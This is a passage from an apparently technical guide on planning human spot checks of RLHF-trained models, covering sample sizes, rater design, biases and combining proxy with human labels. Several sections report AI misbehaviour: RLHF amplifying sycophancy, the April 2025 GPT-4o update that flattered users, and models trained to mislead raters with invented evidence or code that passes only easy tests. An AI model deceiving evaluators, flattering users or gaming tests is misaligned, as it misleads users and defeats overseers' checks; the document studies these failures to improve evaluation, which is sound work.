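Lee shows mathematically that a team can't, in general, reduce the number of judgments it needs by concentrating them on the kinds of prompt where the models differ most. The information in a judgment grows roughly with the square of the margin on that kind of prompt, so a judgment where the margin is 20 points gives about four times as much information as one where it is 10. But the team doesn't know beforehand where the margins are large. In the worst case, the models differ only on the kind of prompt that the team has sampled least, relative to how common it is. Sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is avoids undersampling any of them, and no other allocation can do much better in that worst case.

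A two-stage plan can help if a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference. The team first collects a few judgments on every kind, then spends the rest on the kinds with the largest measured margins. Lee tested this plan by resampling existing judgments. On Chatbot Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as languages, the plan didn't raise average power and sometimes lowered it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power across 15 pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%, with one pair gaining 17.5 points and most gaining nothing.

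Concentrating the judgments also changes the mix of prompts, which changes the overall win rate. If the check is meant to measure users' overall preference, the team has to reweight the results to match the mix of prompts users send.

Lee recommends curated prompts like those in MT-Bench for small budgets. For model pairs in both collections, preferences varied more from prompt to prompt in Chatbot Arena, with about 1.5 times the variance in MT-Bench. But the median margin across all pairs was slightly smaller in MT-Bench (28.5 points) than in Chatbot Arena (32.1), so it isn't clear that curated prompts would reduce the number of judgments needed.

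### Two summarization studies with different answers

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had annotators check which facts from a reference summary appeared in summaries written by different systems, then estimated the statistical power of evaluations of different sizes. They grouped system pairs by their difference in ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference summary's words that a system's summary also contains. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, 100 examples gave a power of only about 0.20, and 500 gave about 0.50. The usual 50 to 100 examples reached 0.80 only when the systems were more than 5 points apart.

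In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded that about 50 examples are enough. FlanT5-XXL, StableLM and GPT-4 summarized 100 news articles from each of three collections, and annotators ranked the summaries. The researchers then drew 1,000 smaller samples from each set of 100. They report that the overall preference between two models never changed when each sample had 50 articles.

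The two results are compatible when annotators strongly prefer one model. On one collection, they preferred GPT-4's summaries to StableLM's 79% of the time. The formula gives about 31 judgments for a margin that large, so 50 should be enough.

They conflict when the models are close. On the same collection, annotators preferred StableLM to FlanT5 only 54% of the time, a margin that takes about 1,640 judgments to detect. The claim that samples of 50 never reversed this preference is hard to accept, because if each article supplied one judgment, about 24% of such samples should have put FlanT5 ahead. The test also checks only whether a sample of 50 agrees with the full set of 100, which may itself be misleading. Shaib and colleagues did not determine how many examples are needed to measure the strength of a preference. A team comparing two checkpoints from one run should base its sample size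 on the results of Liu and colleagues.

### Planning from a pilot

Lee advises teams to collect 30 to 100 decisive judgments as a pilot, then put the measured margin into the formula. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgments. The measured margin is 6 points, and the formula gives 2.63/0.06², or about 731 judgments.

The calculation is right, but the pilot is too small to support it. With 28 wins out of 50, the Wilson interval for the win rate is about 42% to 69%. If the true win rate were 69%, about 74 judgments would be enough. If it were 50%, there would be no preference to detect, however many judgments were collected. If it were 42%, people would prefer the other model.

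A pilot can easily lead a team to plan too small a check. If the true win rate is 55%, the team needs 1,051 judgments, but a pilot of 50 has a more than 40% chance of suggesting fewer than half that many. The error is worse if the team goes ahead only when the pilot looks promising, because those pilots are the most likely to overestimate the margin.

A better approach is to plan for the smallest margin that would change the decision. If the team would keep the earlier checkpoint unless people preferred the later one at least 55% of the time, it should plan for a margin of 5 points, whatever the pilot shows. The pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and for estimating the tie rate, the time per judgment and how often raters agree.

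Collecting judgments until the result is significant raises the false-positive rate. If raters like two models equally and the team tests at five evenly spaced points, each time at the 5% level, it will find a significant difference about 14% of the time. A team that wants to stop early can decide beforehand when to test and use a stricter threshold for every test. With five evenly spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6% keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Wei and colleagues found that planned early stopping reduced the number of judgments by 18% at the same power, because clear differences ended the evaluation sooner.

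### When a judgment counts for less than one

The formula counts only independent, decisive judgments, and a team often has fewer of these than the total it collected. In Lee's Chatbot Arena pairs, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it was 21.1% among pairs with margins of 10 points or less. To get n decisive judgments, a team has to collect n/(1 − t) comparisons, where t is the share of ties. With 21% ties, 263 decisive judgments take about 333 comparisons, and 1,051 take about 1,330.

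Counting each tie as half a win doesn't change this number. It shrinks the margin but also makes the scores less variable. Lee's appendix accounts for the smaller margin but apparently not for the lower variability. It reports that counting ties as half-wins raises the requirement for one of the closer pairs by 61%, from 186 judgments to 300. With ties at about 21%, the correct increase would be about 27%.

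**Several raters on one prompt.** Two raters who compare the same pair of responses tend to agree, so the second judgment adds less information than a judgment on a new prompt. If m raters judge every prompt and the correlation between their choices is ρ, the team has to divide its total number of judgments by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three raters and ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 1.8, so 300 judgments on 100 prompts are equivalent to only about 167 independent ones. These values are realistic. When preferences are evenly balanced, a correlation of 0.4 means that two raters agree 70% of the time, slightly less often than the contractors who trained InstructGPT did. The study of self-assessing image models used three raters on 100 prompts in each comparison.

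If prompts are plentiful, a team that can collect 300 judgments should use 300 prompts with one rater each. Extra raters help when prompts are scarce, but if the correlation between judgments of the same prompt is ρ = 0.4, 100 prompts cannot provide more information than 250 independent judgments, however many raters judge them.

Related prompts have the same effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, as if the test had only about one-ninth as many independent questions. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, however, clustered standard errors were still too small when there were few questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable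 intervals.

Lee found almost no such effect in Chatbot Arena because nearly every judgment of a given pair of models came from a different prompt. This result doesn't show that judgments on a shared prompt are independent.

When one person makes every judgment, that person's taste affects them all. Suppose individual raters' win rates for the model have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The correlation between judgments by the same rater is then about 0.01. Even thousands of judgments from that rater would estimate what people in general prefer no more precisely than 100 independent judgments.

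Raters sometimes compare each of two checkpoints with the starting model instead of with each other, which can take many more judgments. In the invented training run from the previous section, people preferred step 200 to the starting model 66% of the time and step 400 57% of the time. Detecting this 9-point gap with 90% power takes about 610 judgments for each checkpoint, or 1,220 in all, if the two sets use different prompts. Comparing the checkpoints directly takes about 325 judgments if step 200 is expected to win 59% of the time.

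If both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the team can analyse the difference prompt by prompt. Miller recommends this because variation in prompt difficulty that affects both checkpoints cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the variance of the difference falls by about half. (Miller's own example with this correlation gives a reduction of a third, but the paper's formula gives a half.) The total then drops from 1,220 judgments to about 610, which is still nearly twice as many as a direct comparison needs.

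Comparing the chosen model with several rejected candidates raises the chance of a false positive. If it is no better than any of four candidates, four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant difference. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each comparison is tested at the 1.25% level. To detect a true win rate of 60% with 90% power, each comparison then needs about 357 judgments instead of 263, and the four together need about 1,430.

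Arawjo notes that this correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons share prompts, because their errors tend to be correlated. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for this correlation. Four comparisons still require more judgments than one under any correction, so a team that can collect only about 260 judgments should choose one rejected candidate in advance and use them all on that candidate.

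Some methods need fewer human judgments because they combine them with automatic scores, but how well these methods work depends on how closely the scores follow human judgment.

### Showing that a model is no worse

If M is the largest loss the team would accept, a non-inferiority check has to show that the true win rate is above 50% − M. The number of decisive judgments is

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / 4(M + δ)²

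where δ is positive if people prefer the new model and negative if they prefer the old one. Because the team is testing in only one direction, the value for 5% significance is 1.645.

Suppose a team will accept an update as long as its true win rate against the previous version is above 45%, so M is 5 points. If people like the two versions equally, δ is zero, and 90% power takes

(1.645 + 1.28)² / (4 × 0.05²) ≈ 856 judgments

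The number of judgments needed is sensitive to δ. If people prefer the update 53% of the time, about 335 judgments are enough, but if they prefer it 48% of the time, the team needs about 2,380.

With only 100 judgments, the update would have to win at least 54 to show that its true win rate is above 45%. If people liked the two versions equally, that would happen only about 24% of the time. Accepting a larger loss reduces the number of judgments needed. With M at 10 points, 214 are enough for two equally liked versions, but the team might then accept an update that people prefer only slightly more than 40% of the time.

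## Choosing prompts and raters, and what raters miss

More judgments make a win rate more precise, but they can't make up for unsuitable prompts or for faults that raters don't notice. Raters can easily miss the same faults as the reward model, because it learned from the choices of people like them.

### Fresh prompts

A spot check needs prompts that the team used neither to train the reward model nor to choose the checkpoint. If the team reuses the selection prompts, the winner's curse will also inflate the human win rate, because raters will also like the responses that happened to put the checkpoint first. If the check also measures how well the reward model agrees with people, prompts from the reward model's training data will make it look more accurate than it is on new prompts.

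The candidates shouldn't have trained on the prompts either, which is hard to guarantee with public test sets. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that a public collection of real chatbot conversations contains substantial parts of AlpacaEval, so a model trained on those conversations has already seen some of the test. HREF's own test prompts are kept private. A team can write new prompts or set aside recent user requests before training begins.

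### Random and targeted samples

A random sample of user requests gives an unbiased estimate of the win rate, but a targeted sample is better for finding failures. The team might pick prompts on which two proxies disagree or whose responses have extreme rewards, since at least one proxy is probably wrong on those prompts.

A targeted sample can still give an overall win rate if the team reweights it. Suppose two proxies disagree on 200 of 1,000 prompts, and the team judges 100 of those 200 and 100 of the other 800.

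| | Proxies agree | Proxies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts available | 800 | 200 |
| Prompts judged | 100 | 100 |
| Wins for the chosen model | 60 | 40 |
| Weight of each judgment | 8 | 2 |

The raw win rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%. But each judgment in the first column represents eight prompts and each one in the second represents two, so the reweighted win rate is 60 × 8 + 40 × 2 = 560 out of 1,000, or 56%. Each weight is one divided by the prompt's chance of selection. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses the same principle when choosing which items people should label.

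Targeting disagreements makes the estimate of the overall win rate less precise. The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.5 for 200 randomly chosen prompts, so the 200 judgments give about as much precision as 150 random ones. But the team gets 100 judgments where the proxies conflict instead of about 40. Reweighting also requires every prompt to have some chance of selection. If raters see only the disagreements, no weights can recover the overall win rate.

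Balancing task types has similar effects. Most real requests fall into a few types, so Lyu and colleagues collected more than 100 instructions for each of 11 types, including summarization, fact checking and brainstorming. A balanced set shows where a model is weak, but the overall win rate then needs reweighting too.

### What the raters see

Raters should judge the responses that users would get, so the evaluation should use the deployed model's sampling temperature, length limit and system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before a user's message). Such instructions can greatly change the responses. When Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to respond cautiously, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%.

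The team should generate one response per prompt from each model and use it, whatever it looks like. Suppose two models are equally good, but a developer generates four responses from one of them and shows raters the best. If raters share the developer's taste, that model will win 80% of comparisons, because all five responses are equally likely to be the best and four of them are from that model. If the developer picks from two responses instead of four, it will win 67%. Picking the best of several responses from both models is fairer, but then the check compares their best responses instead of their typical ones.

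Both models should answer the same prompts even if raters score responses one at a time. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) also recommends this so that a team can pair the results.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which response. The order of responses should be random because position can sway people without their realizing it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

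If raters like two models equally but pick the left-hand response in 10% of comparisons without considering its content, a model that always appears on the left will win 55% of the time. That lead is as large as many real differences between checkpoints. Randomizing the order brings the expected win rate back to 50%. Putting each model on the left for exactly half the prompts is slightly better, because a random order can still put one model on the left more often.

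Even with the models' names removed, a rater who knows that one model tends to use headings, emoji or a certain opening phrase can often tell which response it wrote. The team can display both responses in the same format, but it can't remove a model's writing style without changing what it is testing.

**Ties.** Raters should be able to say they can't choose. If they have to pick one, they will guess, which adds noise. Suppose they can't choose in 20 of 100 pairs and prefer the selected model in 48 of the other 80. With ties allowed, the win rate among the 80 decided pairs is 60%, which is 1.8 standard errors above 50%. If raters guess on the other 20, the expected win rate over all 100 is 58%, only 1.6 standard errors above 50%.

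Letting raters distinguish "both good" from "both bad" also helps, since two equally bad responses may share a fault. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), 15 participants compared a trained model with its untuned version on medical exam questions and could also answer "Both" or "Neither". The researchers tested whether all four answers were equally common. That test can't establish a preference between the models, because it would also give a significant result if almost everyone had answered "Both". The flaw hardly matters here, since participants chose the trained model more than five times as often as the untuned one. To test for a preference, a team should compare the two models' wins.

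### Authors, crowdworkers and experts

Authors are the most convenient raters because they know the task, need no training, and can look up facts. But they want their own model to win, and blinding is less effective with them because they have usually read enough of its outputs to recognize its style. They are better suited to questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a known trick is visible in a response, which five authors judged in the audit by Wang and colleagues. Raters with no stake in the result are a better choice for judging overall preference.

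Crowdworkers have no such stake, but they need screening. Lyu and colleagues recruited native English speakers with a degree and gave 50 of them a test with ten pairs of responses that were easy to tell apart. They hired 16 people who got at least nine right and paid them $16 an hour. Each judgment took about three minutes, so it cost about 80 cents. At that price, the 263 judgments needed to detect a 60% win rate with 90% power would cost about $210, and the 1,051 needed for 55% about $840.

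A screening test of this kind shows that raters are paying attention, but not that they can spot subtle mistakes. Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses to a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated them below the proper response more than 97% of the time, but the same pool of workers still missed many factual errors.

Experts catch more errors, but their time is expensive. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) needed reliable labels for 1,019 runs of AI agents that operate computers, some of them 100 steps long. Three people independently judged whether the agent had completed its task in each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Including another check of the hardest cases, this took about 800 hours of human work, or 47 minutes per run.

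The right raters also depend on the claim. Doctors are the best judges of whether medical advice is correct, but not of whether patients prefer it, so a team that wants to claim both needs ratings from doctors and patients.

### One rater on many prompts, or several on few

The design effect favours spreading judgments over as many prompts as possible, and most of the evidence supports this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on emotion labels. Spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15 settings, and significantly better in 14.

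*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its simulations, a fixed budget could give more reproducible results with as many as 100 responses on each of a few items. The simulations include variation in how people respond to the same item, and the conclusions probably differ because some of the measures may depend on estimating that variation well. A win rate is only an average over prompts, so one rater per prompt is usually the better choice for a spot check.

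The team should still use many raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items, significant results required a larger budget and more raters. Giving separate groups of raters their own batches of items also increased the variance. Assigning prompts to raters at random is therefore better than giving one person all the coding prompts and another all the letters.

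Several raters per prompt are necessary when the verdict on each single prompt matters, for example when the team wants to measure a proxy's item-level accuracy against a reliable answer. If ρ is the correlation between two raters' judgments of the same item, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where 1 would mean that a second group of k raters would always give the same averages. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which language models make drawings, aims for 0.75, which requires 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up. With ρ = 0.4, that is five. Its pilot covered only 30 drawings, so the researchers planned for the lower end of their estimate of ρ and collected 12 ratings for each drawing.

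A practical compromise is to have one rater judge each prompt and a second judge a random 50 of them. The team then learns roughly how often raters agree without spending much of the budget on repeats.

### When raters share the reward's errors

Collecting more judgments averages out random differences between raters, but not a preference that most of them share. The reward model will have learned that preference from its training data, and training against the reward then shifts the outputs of the model being trained toward it. People in the spot check approve of those outputs because most of them share the preference.

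Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, is the clearest example. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same idealized form of training as Wahi, which weights each response by exp(λ × reward). They show that this training makes agreement with a mistake more common exactly when the average of this weight is higher among responses that agree than among responses that correct the user. Because the exponential gives great weight to high rewards, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can be enough.

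An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. When users make a mistake, the starting model agrees with them 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing response in 62% of pairs, which under the Bradley-Terry model is a reward gap of 0.5. With λ = 4, the share of agreeing responses after training is

0.2 × e² / (0.2 × e² + 0.8) = 65%

The trained model now goes along with the mistake more than three times as often. Suppose new raters with the same taste compare it with the starting model and have no other reason to prefer either. The trained model agrees and the starting model corrects in about 52% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 7%. In the remaining 41%, both do the same thing and raters are indifferent. The trained model's win rate is

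0.52 × 62% + 0.07 × 38% + 0.41 × 50% ≈ 55.5%

A team that collected 1,051 judgments would very probably find a significant preference for the worse model, and collecting more would only make the team more confident in that result.

The mechanism depends on a starting model whose responses vary, because if the model nearly always corrects the mistake, training has few agreeing responses to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that sycophancy then rose in every configuration they considered. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After training on feedback, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more frequent in a marketplace scenario.

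Raters can agree closely and still share an error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, and that checking their agreement can't remove it. For example, twenty tired raters working on one platform with the same short deadline may all miss the same problem.

### Confident wording and length

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a response's style affects how many errors people find in it. They first asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, and another group to rate their overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less, so they are easy to miss in a single preference score.

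They then had models answer in either an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully labelled 300 of them for comparison. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive responses. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but crowdworkers marked more in the cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels aren't a neutral standard, but bias in those labels seems unlikely to explain this reversal.

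Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. This may be partly because good answers sound confident, but a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward confidence itself. Llama 2 Chat was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same rated quality, which Hosking and colleagues offer as preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning increases assertiveness. This part of the study is weak because the two models differ in many other ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

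The effect of length is less predictable, so a team can't assume that its raters will or won't favour longer responses. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers usually preferred the longer response, but the raters in *HREF* did not. Always picking the longer response matched their majority 43.1% of the time, and always picking the shorter one matched it 53.2% of the time. Picking the shorter response worked much better for questions about a given text (65.6% against 28.3%), while picking the longer one worked better when the task was to combine several documents (54.8% against 42.8%).

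Reward models can also learn to favor longer responses even when raters don't. Wu trained reward models on preference data after randomly reversing some of the labels. When half the labels were reversed, they contained no information about preference, yet the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A spot check has a better chance of catching an error like this, because raters have no reason to share it.

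### Wrong answers that raters accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of shared errors with real raters. Its tasks had known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a model had become more correct or only more convincing.

In one task, the model read a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The raters didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more for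 correct decisions.

The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, one fitted to human judgments on the same task and one to Chatbot Arena votes. In programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests. This reward correlated with human ratings (0.59) almost as well as two people's ratings correlated with each other (0.63).

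| Task and reward | Rise in approval by raters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained story models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote less readable code that passed the raters' own tests but failed the full set. Raters spent slightly longer on its programs than on the earlier model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look at a few examples may be misled in the same way.

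In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The story model received only the short opening of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. Both models therefore had little to use except how convincing the argument sounded. In programming, about a third of the prompts were also cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

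Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

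Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, comes with a reply from researchers on the original team. They say that many developers have to shorten their inputs, and that they themselves withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper didn't mention shortening the inputs or withholding the story, and both make misleading arguments more likely.

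The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes models misleading, but it is still good evidence that raters can be misled. Trained, paid and motivated people accepted many more wrong answers from one model than from another, and a spot check based on their approval would have picked the more misleading model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same kind of failure has occurred in a model in public use. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

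OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Experts at the company also talked to the model, as they do before each release. They didn't name sycophancy as a problem, but some worried about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to these concerns and released the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

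A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI had used much the same kind of user approval to help train the model and then to test it. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its A/B tests also use such ratings, along with direct comparisons and usage.

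OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, and to let some users try certain models early and give feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised more ways for users to test models before release.

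In this case an informal human check was right and the company overruled it, but one case doesn't show that such checks are usually right. We know about the testers' doubts because the release went wrong and OpenAI investigated. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish similar doubts about an update that turned out well. To judge how reliable these checks are, we would need to know how often testers object to good updates and how often they approve bad ones.

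Suppose 1 update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 30 faulty ones and 285 sound ones, so fewer than 10% of the updates that worried them would be faulty. Those updates would still be almost twice as likely to be faulty as the average update. That isn't enough to cancel a release, but it is enough to justify finding out what bothers the testers and testing for it.

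### Remedies and what they cost

Three minutes is only enough to skim a 5,000-token story, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. At $16 an hour, allowing 15 minutes instead of three raises the cost of one judgment from 80 cents to $4, and of 263 judgments from about $210 to about $1,050. Wen and colleagues didn't test how much extra time would help. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit, which suggests that careful readers can do the task.

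**Reference answers.** Raters can check responses against a correct answer written by a person. Lyu and colleagues gave such answers to language models acting as judges. The best judge's agreement with people rose from 66.2% to 67.9% on average, but fell on brainstorming and open questions, which have many good answers. They didn't show the references to human raters, so the benefit for people is only a reasonable guess. Someone also has to write an answer for every prompt, and raters may mark down a good response because it takes a different approach.

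If experts cost too much to judge every prompt, they can judge a random subset. Comparing their verdicts with the crowdworkers' on the same responses shows whether the crowdworkers are missing something. If the experts find many more errors in the chosen model's responses than in the comparison model's, a win among crowdworkers isn't a good reason to keep the chosen model.

**Length-matched comparisons.** The team can generate responses to many prompts and show raters only the pairs of similar length. This takes no extra judgments, but the result then applies only to prompts where the two models write responses of similar length. The team can also keep every pair and calculate separate win rates for prompts where the chosen model's response is longer and prompts where it is shorter. Suppose its response is longer on 70 of 100 prompts and wins 45 of those, and is shorter on the other 30 and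 wins 12. Its win rate is 57% overall, but 64% when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter. Weighting the two cases equally would give a win rate of 52%, so much of its lead is associated with length. The lead may still be deserved, because a longer answer may be more useful.

**Questions on specific faults.** Raters can also say whether each response contains a factual error, ignores part of the request or agrees with something false. It is best if the people answering these questions don't also give the overall preference. Hosking and colleagues mixed in off-topic responses that were no less factual than the others, but crowdworkers still marked them down for factual errors, apparently because they already thought the responses were bad. Using separate raters roughly doubles the cost if they judge every pair.

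Asking raters to explain their choice is a weaker alternative. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the next page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. People didn't report the swap in 91% of these cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. Explanations given afterwards are therefore poor evidence of what determined a choice, though this doesn't mean the original choices were random.

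A question about a specific fault can need far fewer judgments than an overall preference. In the invented sycophancy example, detecting the 55.5% preference with 90% power takes about 870 comparisons, and the result favors the wrong model. Asking raters whether each response goes along with the user's mistake would usually reveal the rise from 20% to 65% with about 25 responses from each model. But the team has to suspect the fault first and write prompts in which users are mistaken.

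## Getting more from few human labels

It is better to combine simulated and human evaluations into one estimate than to report them side by side, as teams often do, and leave readers to guess which figure to believe. Suppose a model's win rate is 58% from a simulated annotator on 2,000 prompts and 54% from people on 100 of those prompts. The human judgments, or labels, measure the simulated annotator's average error, and its verdicts on all 2,000 prompts show whether the 100 happened to favour one model. The combined estimate is essentially as unbiased as the human one and can be more precise, although the gain on ordinary preference data is usually small.

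### Subtracting the proxy's average error

The basic calculation has three steps.

1. Average the proxy's verdicts over all 2,000 prompts. Here the proxy gives the chosen model a win rate of 58%.
2. Compare the proxy with people on the 100 prompts that people judged. Suppose the proxy's win rate there is 60% and the human one is 54%, so the proxy is 6 points too high.
3. Subtract that error from the average over all the prompts. The combined estimate is 58 − 6 = 52%.

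You can also reach this estimate by starting from the human win rate of 54%. The proxy's win rate is 2 points higher on the judged prompts than on all prompts, which suggests that the judged prompts were slightly favourable to the chosen model. Subtracting this difference lowers the estimate to 52%.

If the proxy is a poor guide to which prompts favour the model, the team should make only part of this adjustment. A weight λ sets how much (it has nothing to do with the λ that stood for the strength of optimization in earlier sections):

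combined win rate = H + λ(P_all − P_judged)

H is the human win rate, P_judged is the proxy's win rate on the same prompts, and P_all is its win rate on all prompts. With λ = 0 the team ignores the proxy, and with λ = 1 it makes the full adjustment. In the example, λ = 0.36 gives 53.3%.

Statisticians call the proxy's verdict a control variate, a quantity whose average they know well and use to reduce the noise in another average. When a predictive model supplies the verdicts, the method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) explains that the original 2023 version fixes λ at 1, while the later PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

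*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) calculates λ from the judged prompts, as the covariance between human and proxy verdicts divided by the variance of the proxy's verdicts. Using the same labels to set λ and to estimate the win rate introduces a slight bias, which was negligible in the paper's tests. It also adds noise, which with 30 labels raises the estimate's variance by roughly 4%, enough to cancel the benefit of a weak proxy.

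The method requires the judged prompts to be a random subset of all the prompts, because otherwise the proxy's error on them may not be typical. If a team instead chose prompts on which two proxies disagree, it has to weight the labels as it would for a reweighted win rate.

The team also mustn't have used the labels to choose the model or train the proxy. A reward model trained on them would look more accurate on those prompts than elsewhere, and the correction would be too small. The proxy may be the one the team used to choose the model, since any bias it has towards that model is part of the error being measured, but it should score fresh prompts. Suppose P_all came from the 1,000 prompts that the team used to choose among ten equally good checkpoints, and people judged new prompts. The winner's curse would inflate P_all by about 2.4 points, and with λ = 0.36 the combined estimate would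 be about 0.9 points too high.

The correction removes the proxy's average error in one comparison, but the same proxy will make the same mistakes when the team next uses it to choose a checkpoint. The method also doesn't remove errors that raters share with the proxy, because it treats the human judgments as correct.

### How much the proxy adds

The gain depends on the correlation ρ between human and proxy verdicts, counting a win for the chosen model as 1 and a loss as 0. If the proxy scores far more prompts than people judge, the variance of the combined estimate (the square of its standard error) is

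(σ_H² + λ²σ_P² − 2λρσ_Hσ_P) / n

where n is the number of human labels, and σ_H and σ_P are the standard deviations of the human and proxy verdicts. The best λ is ρσ_H/σ_P, which reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²)σ_H²/n. So a team needs a share ρ² fewer labels to reach the same precision.

In a balanced comparison, people prefer each model half the time. If the proxy's errors are also symmetric, both standard deviations are 0.5, and the correlation is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. With 68% agreement, ρ = 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 and ρ² is about 0.13. With the best weight, 100 labels are worth at most 100/(1 − 0.13), or about 115.

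| Agreement with people | Correlation, and best λ | Most that 100 labels are worth | Variance with the best λ | Variance with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 104 | 0.24/n | 0.40/n |
| 68% | 0.36 | 115 | 0.22/n | 0.32/n |
| 75% | 0.50 | 133 | 0.19/n | 0.25/n |
| 80% | 0.60 | 156 | 0.16/n | 0.20/n |
| 90% | 0.80 | 278 | 0.09/n | 0.10/n |

An estimate from human labels alone has a variance of 0.25/n. With 68% agreement and λ fixed at 1, the variance rises to 0.32/n, so the team would do better to ignore the proxy. Fixing λ at 1 helps only if agreement is above 75%.

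The method helps most when the proxy is good. Without a proxy, detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes about 1,051 human judgments. A proxy with 68% agreement reduces that to about 915, and one with 90% agreement reduces it to about 380.

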